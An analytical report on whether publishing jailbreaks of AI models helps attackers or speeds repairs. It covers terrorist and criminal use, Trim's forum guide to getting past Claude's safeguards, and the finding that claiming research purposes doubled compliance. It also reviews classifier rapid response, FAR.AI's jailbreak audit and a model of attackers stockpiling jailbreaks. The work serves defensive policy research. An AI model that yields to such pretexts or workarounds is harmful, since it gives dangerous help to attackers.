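The teams' ways around safeguards seem to have been simple. One commander said that users could give a harmless reason for a request, and the teams tried another model if the first still refused. The ISIS trainers may have learned some of these methods from public sources, but the published accounts of Juelich's study don't cover where the trainers learned them. The trainers could have taught methods this simple even if no researcher had published a jailbreak.

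Juelich's evidence comes from interviews, which show what people remember, or say they remember, but can't establish exactly what a model answered or whether the answer was correct. One former member said the group had learned from AI how to make its bombs more powerful. That may be true, but more practice or better materials could also have improved the bombs.

The study does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, and according to HSToday, it does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS International quotes a passage that sounds less cautious, according to which several simultaneous improvements enabled complex operations, such as coordinated drone attacks, that no single improvement would have made possible.

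Some of the evidence is also hard to date. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews mostly to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. ADF Magazine says the interviewees included commanders and specialists last involved with the groups in 2024. Most of the AI use they described took place that year, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved considerably since. Juelich did not test whether the same methods would work now. Her study is therefore good evidence that an organised group got past what she calls "some safeguards", but weak evidence about the best-protected models of late 2026.

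Extremists also teach one another online. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), the researchers Yuri Neves and Emily Klein describe messaging channels whose members exchange prompts, discuss how to get the answers they want and share the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. An ISIS media outlet published a guide to using AI in 2025. A journal or university that restricted jailbreak papers would have no control over this material.

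### Trim's tutorial and product

Criminals also publish jailbreaks for one another. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) reports that Trim, the Russian-speaking hacker who built an attack tool on jailbroken Claude models, began by joining a Russian-language cybercrime forum in March and posting a guide to six ways of getting past Claude Opus's safeguards. He also suggested other models to try when Claude refused and told readers where to buy cheap access. He said he was new to the forum and wanted to earn its members' trust. Another user replied in technical detail and confirmed the methods.

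On 21 June Trim returned with a finished product that scans websites for security weaknesses. It combined Claude Opus 4.8 and a second AI model with 14 conventional scanning tools. He offered free access to the first 50 testers and looked for partners to help him make money from it.

This is good evidence that criminals share jailbreaks, and that someone can turn them into a product within about three months. It doesn't show that Trim depended on published research. Maor does not say where the six techniques came from, and Trim presented them as methods he relied on for his income. Trim was advertising, so his claims about how well the techniques worked deserve some scepticism. Maor's employer, Cato Networks, sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

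One part of the product does appear to come from leaked material. Trim said he had adapted the product's instructions for Claude from Fable 5's system prompt, the hidden text a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Pliny published what he described as that system prompt, but Maor does not say whether Trim used Pliny's version. Maor considers the leak very significant because attackers who know a model's exact rules can look for ways around each one.

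That is plausible, but Maor also calls the system prompt the primary mechanism telling Fable 5 what it must never do. This understates the role of refusal training and classifiers, which keep working after someone has read the prompt. Trim was also using the text with a different model, and Maor offers no comparison showing that the text improved the product. The leak may have saved Trim some work without being essential.

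### Rewording a request

Some attackers can get help without any special technique. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, reports the results of almost 2,500 requests to 27 models. The organisation based the requests on real terrorist use cases and sent each one once, in English, with no established jailbreak and no follow-up. About a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what someone could easily find through a web search.

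| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Answers that refused completely | 57% |
| Answers that began with a refusal but then supplied the content | 15% |
| Compliance when the request stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the same request claimed to be for research | 42% |
| Compliance by two open-weight models with their refusals removed | 89% and 100% |

Claiming to do research therefore more than doubled compliance, without any change to the technical content. But this probably exaggerates how much an attacker gains by lying, because few attackers would announce a harmful purpose. Requests that gave no reason would be a fairer comparison, and the tests included some, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, a longer account of the project published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

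The averages are also a poor guide to any particular chatbot. Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight, and the sample ranged from small models to large flagships. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. Results also varied by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about some other kinds of weapon.

Tech Against Terrorism judged whether an answer was useful by having an AI agent run equivalent web searches and comparing the answer with what a competent person could have gathered in a similar time. This is a better test than counting refusals because it addresses the common objection that the information is already online. But the organisation designed and graded the tests itself and campaigns for stronger safeguards, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

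When a model already answers many plain requests, a published jailbreak adds little for someone who wants to misuse it.

### Using other people's accounts

Attackers can also keep trying after a ban by getting another account. Google reported in May 2026 that attackers were registering accounts automatically and switching between them, partly to exploit free trials. They also bought access through intermediaries that hid their identity. By September, according to SecurityBrief, the cost of advanced models was driving a trade in stolen AI accounts.

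Stolen access is prominent in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use someone's paid account. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. When attackers use a stolen key, the victim pays for the computing and the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer.

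Anthropic attributes the scale of these operations largely to agents that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. In 2025 it described how a suspected state-backed group organised such agents. By September 2026 it had found similar methods among every class of attacker it investigated, and noted that publicly available software does much of the same work. Published tools therefore seem to help attackers, but these tools organise attacks rather than bypass a model's safeguards.

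Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so the cases can't show how common any method is. Only one, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos models. Attackers may have preferred less protected models, or Anthropic may have failed to detect some misuse. Fable 5 had also been available for only about two months of the period.

Other misuse consists of work that a chatbot would do for almost anyone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes how the company banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network. The account holders had used ChatGPT to translate and write posts, and sometimes to produce batches of short social media comments. Such requests rarely need a jailbreak, because the deception lies in who posts the comments and why.

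### Open-weight models as a substitute

Attackers can use an open-weight model instead of a jailbreak. Other people have already removed the refusals from many such models, including some large ones within days of their release. *Guardrails Under Test* says the altered copies circulate on the same public sites as the originals. It argues that these copies are close to ideal for terrorists, because they are cheap and easy to use and no company can watch the conversation or withdraw access.

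Attackers gain privacy by running a model on their own computers. The Iranian group that used pretexts with Gemini also asked it for help with a script that contained an encryption key and the address of a server controlling the group's malware. Google used this information to disrupt the group's campaign. It would not have seen the script if the group had run its own model locally.

An attacker may not need to remove a model's refusals. In June 2025 Google found that a Russian government-backed group was attacking Ukraine with malware that got its commands from an open-weight Qwen model. The commands collected system information and copied documents. Requests for such commands would look fairly ordinary without information about whose computer they would run on, so the group probably had little need for a jailbreak.

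But open-weight models are an imperfect substitute, because removing refusals can make a model perform worse, and even the unaltered versions trail the best closed models. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights became public in July 2026. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that it reached step 17 of a 32-step cyberattack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

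These results suggest that a jailbreak for a closed model would make little difference to an attack that Kimi K3 can already carry out, but could help a great deal with the later steps, which Kimi K3 usually did not reach. A skilled group attempting a difficult attack therefore has more reason to look for such a jailbreak than a novice whose task an open-weight model can handle.

### How far the evidence supports each claim

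Attackers clearly use jailbreaks, at least if giving the model a false reason for a request counts as one. The best evidence is Google's admission that its model gave state-backed hackers useful information, since companies have little reason to invent failures of their own safeguards. Juelich's interviews and Trim's tutorial support the same conclusion for terrorists and criminals.

There is less evidence that attackers use published jailbreaks, and almost all of it concerns ready-made prompts and informal guides. State-backed hackers tried public prompts on Gemini. On the criminal forums Hughes and colleagues studied, users relied on well-established jailbreaks for open-weight models. Trim's readers could copy his methods. None of these cases involves a real attack traced to an academic paper.

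That gap is weak evidence that attackers ignore research. Criminals don't say where they learned a technique, and developers rarely publish the prompts they find. An attacker who ran a researcher's code might produce a prompt that looked nothing like the examples in the paper. Groups that keep private collections of jailbreaks would also leave outsiders little to study.

The claim that publication increased the harm has the least support. To prove it, an investigator would have to show that the attacker took the technique from a publication, that the attacker had no equally good alternative, that the technique worked, and that the model's answers made the attack worse. The public prompts that state-backed hackers pasted into Gemini did not work. Boko Haram's methods apparently worked, but there is no sign that they depended on publication.

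Counts of AI-assisted attacks don't show whether published jailbreaks contributed to them. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI helped with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths. A chatbot can help with a plot without being jailbroken, and some or all of those people might have died without its help. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that AI may provide information faster but is unlikely to make an attack more successful. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* notes that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and that groups often prefer simple methods for their reliability. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that a determined person can find most information, but thinks a chatbot that coaches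 its user is more dangerous than a manual.

Developers could provide much better evidence by comparing conversations from accounts banned for serious misuse with the jailbreaks that were public at the time. They could then report how often the conversations used a public jailbreak and how often it worked. If use of a technique rose sharply among those accounts soon after someone published it, publication would be a likely cause. Limiting the comparison to serious misuse would exclude most of the researchers and hobbyists who try any new jailbreak.

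Until developers release such figures, the lack of a confirmed case is more reassuring about ordinary cybercrime than about biological weapons. Cybercrime is common, so investigators have had many chances to notice criminals using a published jailbreak. Attempts to make biological weapons are rare and secretive, and a first confirmed case could come too late to be a useful warning.

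## Whether disclosure speeds up repair

Publishing jailbreaks may give attackers some help, but it may still be worthwhile if developers repair their models sooner as a result. Whether they do depends on how they make repairs, and on whether they lack information about jailbreaks or lack the people and money to deal with them.

### What a repair involves

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can retrain the model or update the classifier that screens requests and answers. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its refusal training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A classifier is much smaller, and the developer can replace it without changing the model.

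Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company revised one of its classifiers that summer. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", its rules for which requests to block, and asked internal and outside experts to comment. They then produced training examples that followed the new rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still blocked harmful requests. The work took several weeks. Anthropic wanted this update to let more harmless requests through, but a developer can repair a jailbreak in much the same way, by adding examples of it to the training data.

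Anthropic was faster after Amazon's report on Fable 5. By 30 June, 18 days after the government order that took the model offline, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases Fable 5 may reveal some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier blocks variations.

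The classifier also blocked more requests from ordinary programmers. This was hard to avoid because Amazon's researchers had presented their requests as maintenance, and a classifier that stops such requests will also stop some from programmers who really are doing maintenance.

Anthropic later relaxed its cybersecurity safeguards. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its coding tool can expect these safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session. This is partly because Fable 5.1 may now search for software vulnerabilities, although it still may not write code to exploit them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, so Anthropic had blocked the behaviour in a hurry and then, within months, decided that much of it was acceptable.

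Fable 5's biology safeguards followed a similar course. The model launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and the August update cut the number of interventions by about 85%. A developer under pressure can block too much at first and then spend weeks working out what to allow. Disclosure can speed up the blocking, but it does little to help the developer decide what to allow, which requires good examples of harmless requests.

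### Learning from a single example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) doubted that anyone would soon build a model that resists every jailbreak. Attackers had publicly broken even some of the best new defences within hours of release. The researchers therefore studied how well a developer could protect a model after seeing only a few examples of an attack.

The researchers gave the defender one or more successful examples of each of six known attack strategies. For each strategy, a language model made 1,000 attempts at writing similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, a step they call proliferation. They used this material, along with ordinary conversations, to adapt five kinds of defence, which they tested on three models. They then measured how often new attacks succeeded. Some used the same strategies as the examples, and others used variants the defender had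 never seen, to imitate attackers who adapt.

The best defence was a retrained classifier that screened each request before it reached the model. With one example per strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% for the original strategies and 93.6% for the variants. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 12% without the extra examples and about 1.3% with all of them. Filters that matched particular text patterns also worked well against the original strategies, but considerably less well against the variants.

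The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. That result may make the method look a little better than it is, because the classifier had probably never been trained on this kind of conversation, and some of its improvement may have come from adapting to it. The researchers also chose the variants themselves. They warn that attackers who know about rapid response may design attacks to exploit its weaknesses.

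If one example is enough to repair a flaw, a developer can get most of what it needs from a single private report, and making the prompt public adds little. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend responsible disclosure and bounty programmes, which help developers find jailbreaks early. They consider rapid response better suited to misuse that takes a long series of exchanges, because the developer has time to react. It may be inadequate if a single answer could cause serious harm.

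Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic uses the method in its safeguards and that OpenAI has proposed something similar. They also found that attackers could corrupt the retraining by submitting doctored jailbreaks, making the new classifier block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. Developers therefore have to check reports carefully before using them, which takes time, especially when anyone can submit one.

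A developer can also find jailbreaks without a report. The weekly retraining that Piet and colleagues tested worked as well with the detector's own labels as with human labels. They also built a second system to catch entirely new kinds of attack. It separates a suspected jailbreak from the harmful request it carries, combines the jailbreak with other harmful requests, and checks whether the model answers them. When both systems wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, the second system missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector. But it caught some new kinds of attack that the detector had missed.

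A company that runs its own model could use such a system to find jailbreaks in its users' conversations. Outside reports would then matter most for jailbreaks that nobody has used yet, or that attackers use too rarely for the company to notice. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with downloaded copies, so it relies much more on those reports.

### FAR.AI's audit of four developers

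*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which gives the full results behind FAR.AI's ranking, shows that leading models do not all resist well-known techniques. Every developer can read the same papers and forums, so this suggests that publication does not reliably lead to repairs.

The team started from 67 building blocks, most of which it adapted from papers, public code and online communities. Its program made 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced red-teamer made another 500. The team tried them all on a small set of harmful requests and tested the promising ones on larger sets. The team called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five subjects, such as biological weapons or hacking.

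| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, though the expert had not designed them for any particular model. The team also found no universal jailbreaks for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's good results were not limited to one release.

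The models with counts of zero may still be vulnerable. In a sample checked by people, the automated judges missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If they missed the same share throughout, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, and the team could have missed a fairly reliable jailbreak for the other two. The team also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which can be particularly effective against well-protected models. Days after FAR.AI published the ranking, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that researchers had found a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

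The audit is better evidence about low-effort, well-known techniques, which publication should have helped developers fix. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared prompts, so they usually wrote new prompts based on the same ideas. These still worked on Grok and Gemini. Publishing a prompt may therefore lead developers to block it without fixing the underlying weakness.

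A developer's defenses can also improve in one subject but not in others. The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more vulnerable.

### The old jailbreak that still worked

DeepSeek appears not to have blocked even the exact wording of a public jailbreak. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine reported in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, refused every harmful request they asked plainly. But a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request. An attacker would have needed only about 15 minutes to use it. Two other attacks, which would have taken 45 and 150 minutes, succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability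 in biology, chemistry and coding.

DeepSeek could have trained the new model to resist the old jailbreak before releasing the files, or added a classifier to its own online service, which the researchers tested. Publication gave attackers a working prompt and apparently didn't lead to a repair. However, this is only one case, and it isn't clear whether anyone at DeepSeek had seen the post.

Maple and colleagues got a much better result for the same model. In their benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B all gave unsafe answers less often to requests that used known jailbreaks than to plain requests. Both results can be right, because Maple and colleagues measured the average effect of a set of jailbreaks, whereas FAR.AI looked for any jailbreak that worked. An outdated jailbreak may lower the average by making a request look more suspicious, but an attacker can ignore the failures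 and use the one prompt that works.

### How long it takes experts to break a model

The UK AI Security Institute has measured progress by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's summary of the institute's December 2025 findings, says this time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, about a 40-fold increase. Every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable.

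Davies, who works at the institute, gave more detail in a talk that month. The testers broke one model in about 10 minutes, using a public attack they already knew. Another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The 10 minutes therefore shows how quickly an expert can reuse someone else's jailbreak, while the seven hours shows how long it takes when no such shortcut works. The comparison suggests that known attacks can stop working within six months, and that a public jailbreak can save an attacker several hours.

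Times varied widely around the averages. For one model, testers took about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes to find one for other kinds of harmful content. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies calls time a rough measure. Testers also keep getting better, so a model that takes as long to break as its predecessor may be better protected.

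The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 in 2026 also took hours or days, but they aren't part of a consistent series, so they can't show how fast safeguards are improving. Safeguards also now restrict access to more dangerous abilities than they used to. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models already outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting chemistry and biology lab work by late 2025.

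### Evidence from software

Researchers have studied software patches for many years, but nobody has published a comparable set of repair times for jailbreaks. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and another vulnerability database to show that once a software flaw became public, the chance of the company releasing a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. Companies also responded faster to severe flaws and more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled.

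Attackers respond to disclosure as well. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase With Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that attacks jumped when a company released a patch for a flaw that had been secret, and then gradually declined. Attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw before everyone has installed the patch. When the flaw was already public, a patch reduced the number of attacks.

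*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) found a much larger effect for flaws that attackers had already been using in secret. It identified 18 such flaws, which attackers had typically exploited for 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000. Disclosure warned victims, but it also let many more attackers exploit the flaws.

In software, publication puts pressure on companies and also attracts attackers. The pressure probably works on AI companies too, since they care about their customers and reputation. Attackers who study a patch should be less dangerous than in software when a model runs on its developer's servers, where nobody is left using the old version, and more dangerous for open-weight models, whose old copies never get a patch.

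These studies also measured when companies released patches, which is a clearer event than the repair of a jailbreak. A company under public pressure could quickly block the exact prompt that was published and announce a fix. If that counted as a repair, publication would seem to speed up repair even if the next version of the prompt succeeded.

### What publication adds to a private report

A private report gives the developer the same prompt as a public one, and several private reports have led to repairs. Davies says his team found attacks on ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's classifiers, reported them, and worked with the companies to fix them. Anthropic fixed the Amazon jailbreak without anyone publishing the technique.

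That last repair did happen under outside pressure, since the government had just taken the model away from its users. But the pressure came from a government order and news about the dispute, so it did not require making the prompt public. A regulator could create a milder form of the same pressure by setting deadlines for repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think an independent clearing house would provide a basis for such deadlines.

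Private reporting works less well when the company isn't interested, as the mixed response to Barton-Cooper's jailbreak showed. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, even FAR.AI, which has contacts at many developers, has no guarantee that a developer will act on a particular finding.

Publication can reach companies that nobody thought to contact, and researchers who build defences. Peng and colleagues tested rapid response against six attack strategies that others had already described, reproducing them with a software toolkit. Without working attacks, they couldn't have measured whether their defence worked. Timm and colleagues also relied heavily on public techniques. These studies are probably the strongest evidence that publishing jailbreaks has helped defenders, though the benefit came through later research rather than immediate repair. They don't show that the attacks had to be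 public while they still worked.

FAR.AI is trying to get the benefits of both private and public disclosure. It sent the companies an unredacted version of its audit before publishing the scores, and it still offers that version to governments, developers and established security researchers who ask for it. The public ranking puts pressure on companies that scored poorly without giving attackers finished prompts. FAR.AI plans to update the ranking as new models come out, so later results for Grok and Gemini will give some indication of whether the pressure worked.

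Even a large improvement would be hard to interpret, because the companies might have improved their safeguards anyway. A better test would record when each developer received a report and made a repair, whether the repair stopped variations of the jailbreak, and when the technique became public. Researchers could then compare similar jailbreaks that went public at different times, much as Arora, Krishnan and colleagues did for software. The statistics on repair times that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish would be a first step toward such a test.

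### Disclosure or investment

Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards mainly to effort and money. Companies gained much more from building separate classifiers and training their models specifically to resist jailbreaks than from making the models smarter. Some people had expected greater intelligence alone to make models harder to jailbreak, but in data from a jailbreaking competition, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

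The difference between five hours and 10 minutes on a single model supports his view. The company had access to the same research for every subject but had concentrated its protection on biology. FAR.AI's results also support his view, since Google and SpaceXAI could read the same public material as Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology".

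The companies with the best results had also been working on layered defences for longer. Timm and colleagues date Anthropic's to May 2025 and OpenAI's to July 2025, and credit more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. Amazon's report came later, so it can't have been the reason for the move.

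Disclosure can still affect how much companies invest and in what. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic set up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Public jailbreaks may also have persuaded companies to build classifiers, though no study has separated their influence from that of commercial worries, government pressure or the companies' own testing. Companies no longer depend entirely on outsiders for examples of jailbreaks. OpenAI used its own AI attackers to produce some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra, which resisted hostile prompts far better than its predecessor.

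A new jailbreak report is most useful to a company that already has people and systems ready to act on it. Such a company can use one privately reported jailbreak to improve a classifier within weeks. If a company leaves a well-known jailbreak working from one model to the next, publishing another is unlikely to change that unless customers or governments start to insist on a repair.

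## What keeping a technique secret achieves

Keeping a jailbreak secret protects people only until someone else finds it. If an attacker already has the technique, secrecy mainly keeps defenders from learning about it. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how often people discover the same jailbreak independently, and on what attackers do with the jailbreaks they already have.

### Similar jailbreaks, found separately

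Nobody has measured how often different people find similar jailbreaks, but there are individual cases. In September 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper turned his safety tool into a universal jailbreak and kept the prompt private. This did not prevent Pliny the Liberator from later posting a jailbreak that relied on a similar idea. Barton-Cooper suspects that they both found a natural weakness in language models.

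Academics have had the same experience. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (2025) credits another team that had a similar intuition and released its paper slightly earlier, in October 2024. Such overlaps may be common, given the complaint on ICLR Blogposts that most jailbreak papers look the same.

These cases can't show how often different people find the same technique, because outsiders notice an overlap only when both finders disclose what they found. A criminal who had found the same technique would have kept quiet. Even a finder may not notice an overlap at first. Barton-Cooper chose the features of his prompt to make his data tool work, and learned only later that other people had already documented every technique in it.

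### How long software flaws stay secret

The evidence from software is better. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed 207 exploits for flaws that had no public patch when the exploits' developers found them. The records covered 2002 to 2016 and came from a private group of exploit developers that Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY. Such groups usually sell to governments and defence contractors, so they have good reason to keep flaws secret.

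Ablon and Bogart estimated how long secrecy lasts from the 127 exploits with a known discovery date whose flaws were either still secret or had become public through someone else. Many were still secret when the study ended, and leaving those out would have made lifetimes look too short. The researchers therefore used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

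The median exploit survived 5.07 years before someone else disclosed the flaw. The mean was 6.9 years, though that figure required extrapolating beyond the data. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the kind of software reliably predicted how long an exploit lasted, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect.

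The share of flaws that other people rediscovered depends heavily on the length of the period. Over all 14 years it was about 40%. A stockpile owner who threw out publicly known flaws once a year would typically lose 5.76% each time, and one who did so every 90 days would typically lose 0.87%. Someone can therefore use the same data to argue that rediscovery is common or that it is rare. The survival estimate implies a higher annual loss of about 13%, probably because it leaves out exploits whose status was unclear and because losses varied a great deal from year to year.

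*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap in a larger set of over 2,600 flaws, 12.7% of which had more than one independent discoverer. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android, over different periods. For these two products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure, which suggests that people often search the same code at the same time. If people also often look for the same jailbreaks at the same time, a long embargo is riskier.

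Both studies probably miss some overlap. Ablon and Bogart compared one secretive group's flaws with those the public knew about, so a flaw known to two secretive groups but not to the public would count as undiscovered. They note that the overlap between such groups could be higher than what they measured, because the groups look for similar things, or lower, because each needs only a few flaws in any given product.

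A hint can also be enough to expose a secret technique. Ablon and Bogart were told that an experienced developer can find a flaw after learning only which piece of code contains it. A general description of a jailbreak may likewise be enough for an expert to work out the rest. Announcing only that a universal jailbreak exists, as Pliny did in July 2026, gives a searcher much less information.

### What automated search changes

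Ablon and Bogart suggest that the overlap in their data may be low because people who sell exploits and people who report flaws use different methods. For example, some groups study code by hand, while others run automatic testing programs. If everyone used the same techniques, even deeply buried flaws could often be rediscovered.

AI agents that search for jailbreaks make independent rediscovery more likely. Many of their users will run similar models and start from the same published attacks, so they should often arrive at similar results. Automation also makes searching easier, so more people will do it. If automation made rediscovery ten times as fast as in Ablon and Bogart's data, the chance of someone else finding a given technique would rise from under 1% to about 8% over 90 days, and from about 6% to 45% over a year. A short embargo would still be fairly safe then, but permanent secrecy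 would not.

However, developers can run the same searches and fix the weaknesses that are easiest to find, so the remaining techniques would be harder for anyone to discover. Ablon and Bogart cite a 2015 model by Katie Moussouris and a colleague in which the overlap in discoveries was 9% for software without security testing and 0.08% for more secure software. Automation might similarly make rediscovery more common on weakly protected models and rarer on the best-protected ones.

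An attacker also doesn't need the secret jailbreak if another works equally well. FAR.AI's random search found dozens of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. Keeping any one of them secret would hardly hinder an attacker who could run that search. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5, so keeping a working jailbreak for that model secret may deny attackers something they can't easily replace.

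### Attackers who wait for a better model

Attackers also have a reason to keep techniques secret. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post from July 2026, points out that using a jailbreak exposes it to the developer, who may then block it. An attacker with a good jailbreak might therefore save it for a more capable model. If many do so, safeguards will look stronger than they are, because defenders see only the attacks people are willing to reveal.

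The post models the choice using the jailbreak's half-life h, the time after which it has a 50% chance of still working. It might stop working because the developer improves a classifier, someone else reports it, or it fails on newer models. After a wait of Δ months, the chance that it still works is 2^(−Δ/h).

Let τ be the time in which AI capability doubles. The post assumes that a successful attack is worth one unit today and gains another unit with each doubling, so its value after Δ months is 1 + Δ/τ. If a jailbreak would bring in $100 now, it would bring in $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. Multiplying the chance of success by the value gives the expected value of waiting:

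U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

To find the best wait, differentiate with respect to Δ:

U′(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × [1/τ − (ln 2/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)]

The term 1/τ is what the attacker gains by waiting a little longer for a better model. The other term in the brackets is what the attacker loses because the jailbreak may fail in the meantime. The loss grows with time, since there is more value at stake, while the gain stays the same. The attacker should stop waiting when the two are equal:

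1/τ = (ln 2/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Multiplying both sides by τh/ln 2 gives h/ln 2 = τ + Δ, so the best wait is

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

or zero if that number is negative. Waiting is more attractive when jailbreaks last longer and when AI improves faster.

The post used a doubling time of 4.3 months for the length of task that a model completes half the time. The figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and measures task length by how long a skilled person needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time was down to 3.6 months in November 2026. If the doubling time is 3.6 months and the jailbreak's half-life is six months, the best wait is 6/0.693 − 3.6, or about 5.1 months. By then the jailbreak has a 56% chance of still working and would be worth 2.40 times as much, so its expected value is about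 1.34 times that of immediate use.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance that it still works | Value if it works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 months | 0.7 months | 85% | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| 6 months | 5.1 months | 56% | 2.40 | 1.34 |
| 12 months | 13.7 months | 45% | 4.81 | 2.18 |
| 24 months | 31.0 months | 41% | 9.62 | 3.93 |

Waiting has no benefit if the jailbreak's half-life is below τ × ln 2, or about 2.5 months. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025, and at that slower pace a jailbreak would have needed a half-life of almost five months to be worth saving. Faster progress in AI therefore makes stockpiling more attractive, even if safeguards stay the same.

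### What a report does to a stockpile

Suppose a group is saving a jailbreak with a half-life of 12 months. If someone else finds it and reports it to the developer, who then blocks it, the group loses more than twice the value it would have got from using the jailbreak immediately. Frequent reports also affect jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet, because they shorten the typical half-life. Once that falls below 2.5 months, an attacker does better to use a jailbreak at once, on a weaker model, than to save it. Some attacks would then come sooner, but they would probably do less damage, and the developer could learn from them.

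Reporting a jailbreak privately does nearly as much against stockpiles of secret techniques as publishing it, as long as the developer acts on the report, because the developer learns of the jailbreak either way. But publication also gives the technique to people who had not found it, and they can use it until the developer fixes the problem, or indefinitely on copies of an open-weight model.

Telling nobody about a jailbreak keeps it from new users, but it is the worst choice for reducing existing stockpiles because it leaves them all intact. A confidentiality agreement that lets the finder tell only one developer can have a similar effect, since attackers can keep saving the technique for other companies' models.

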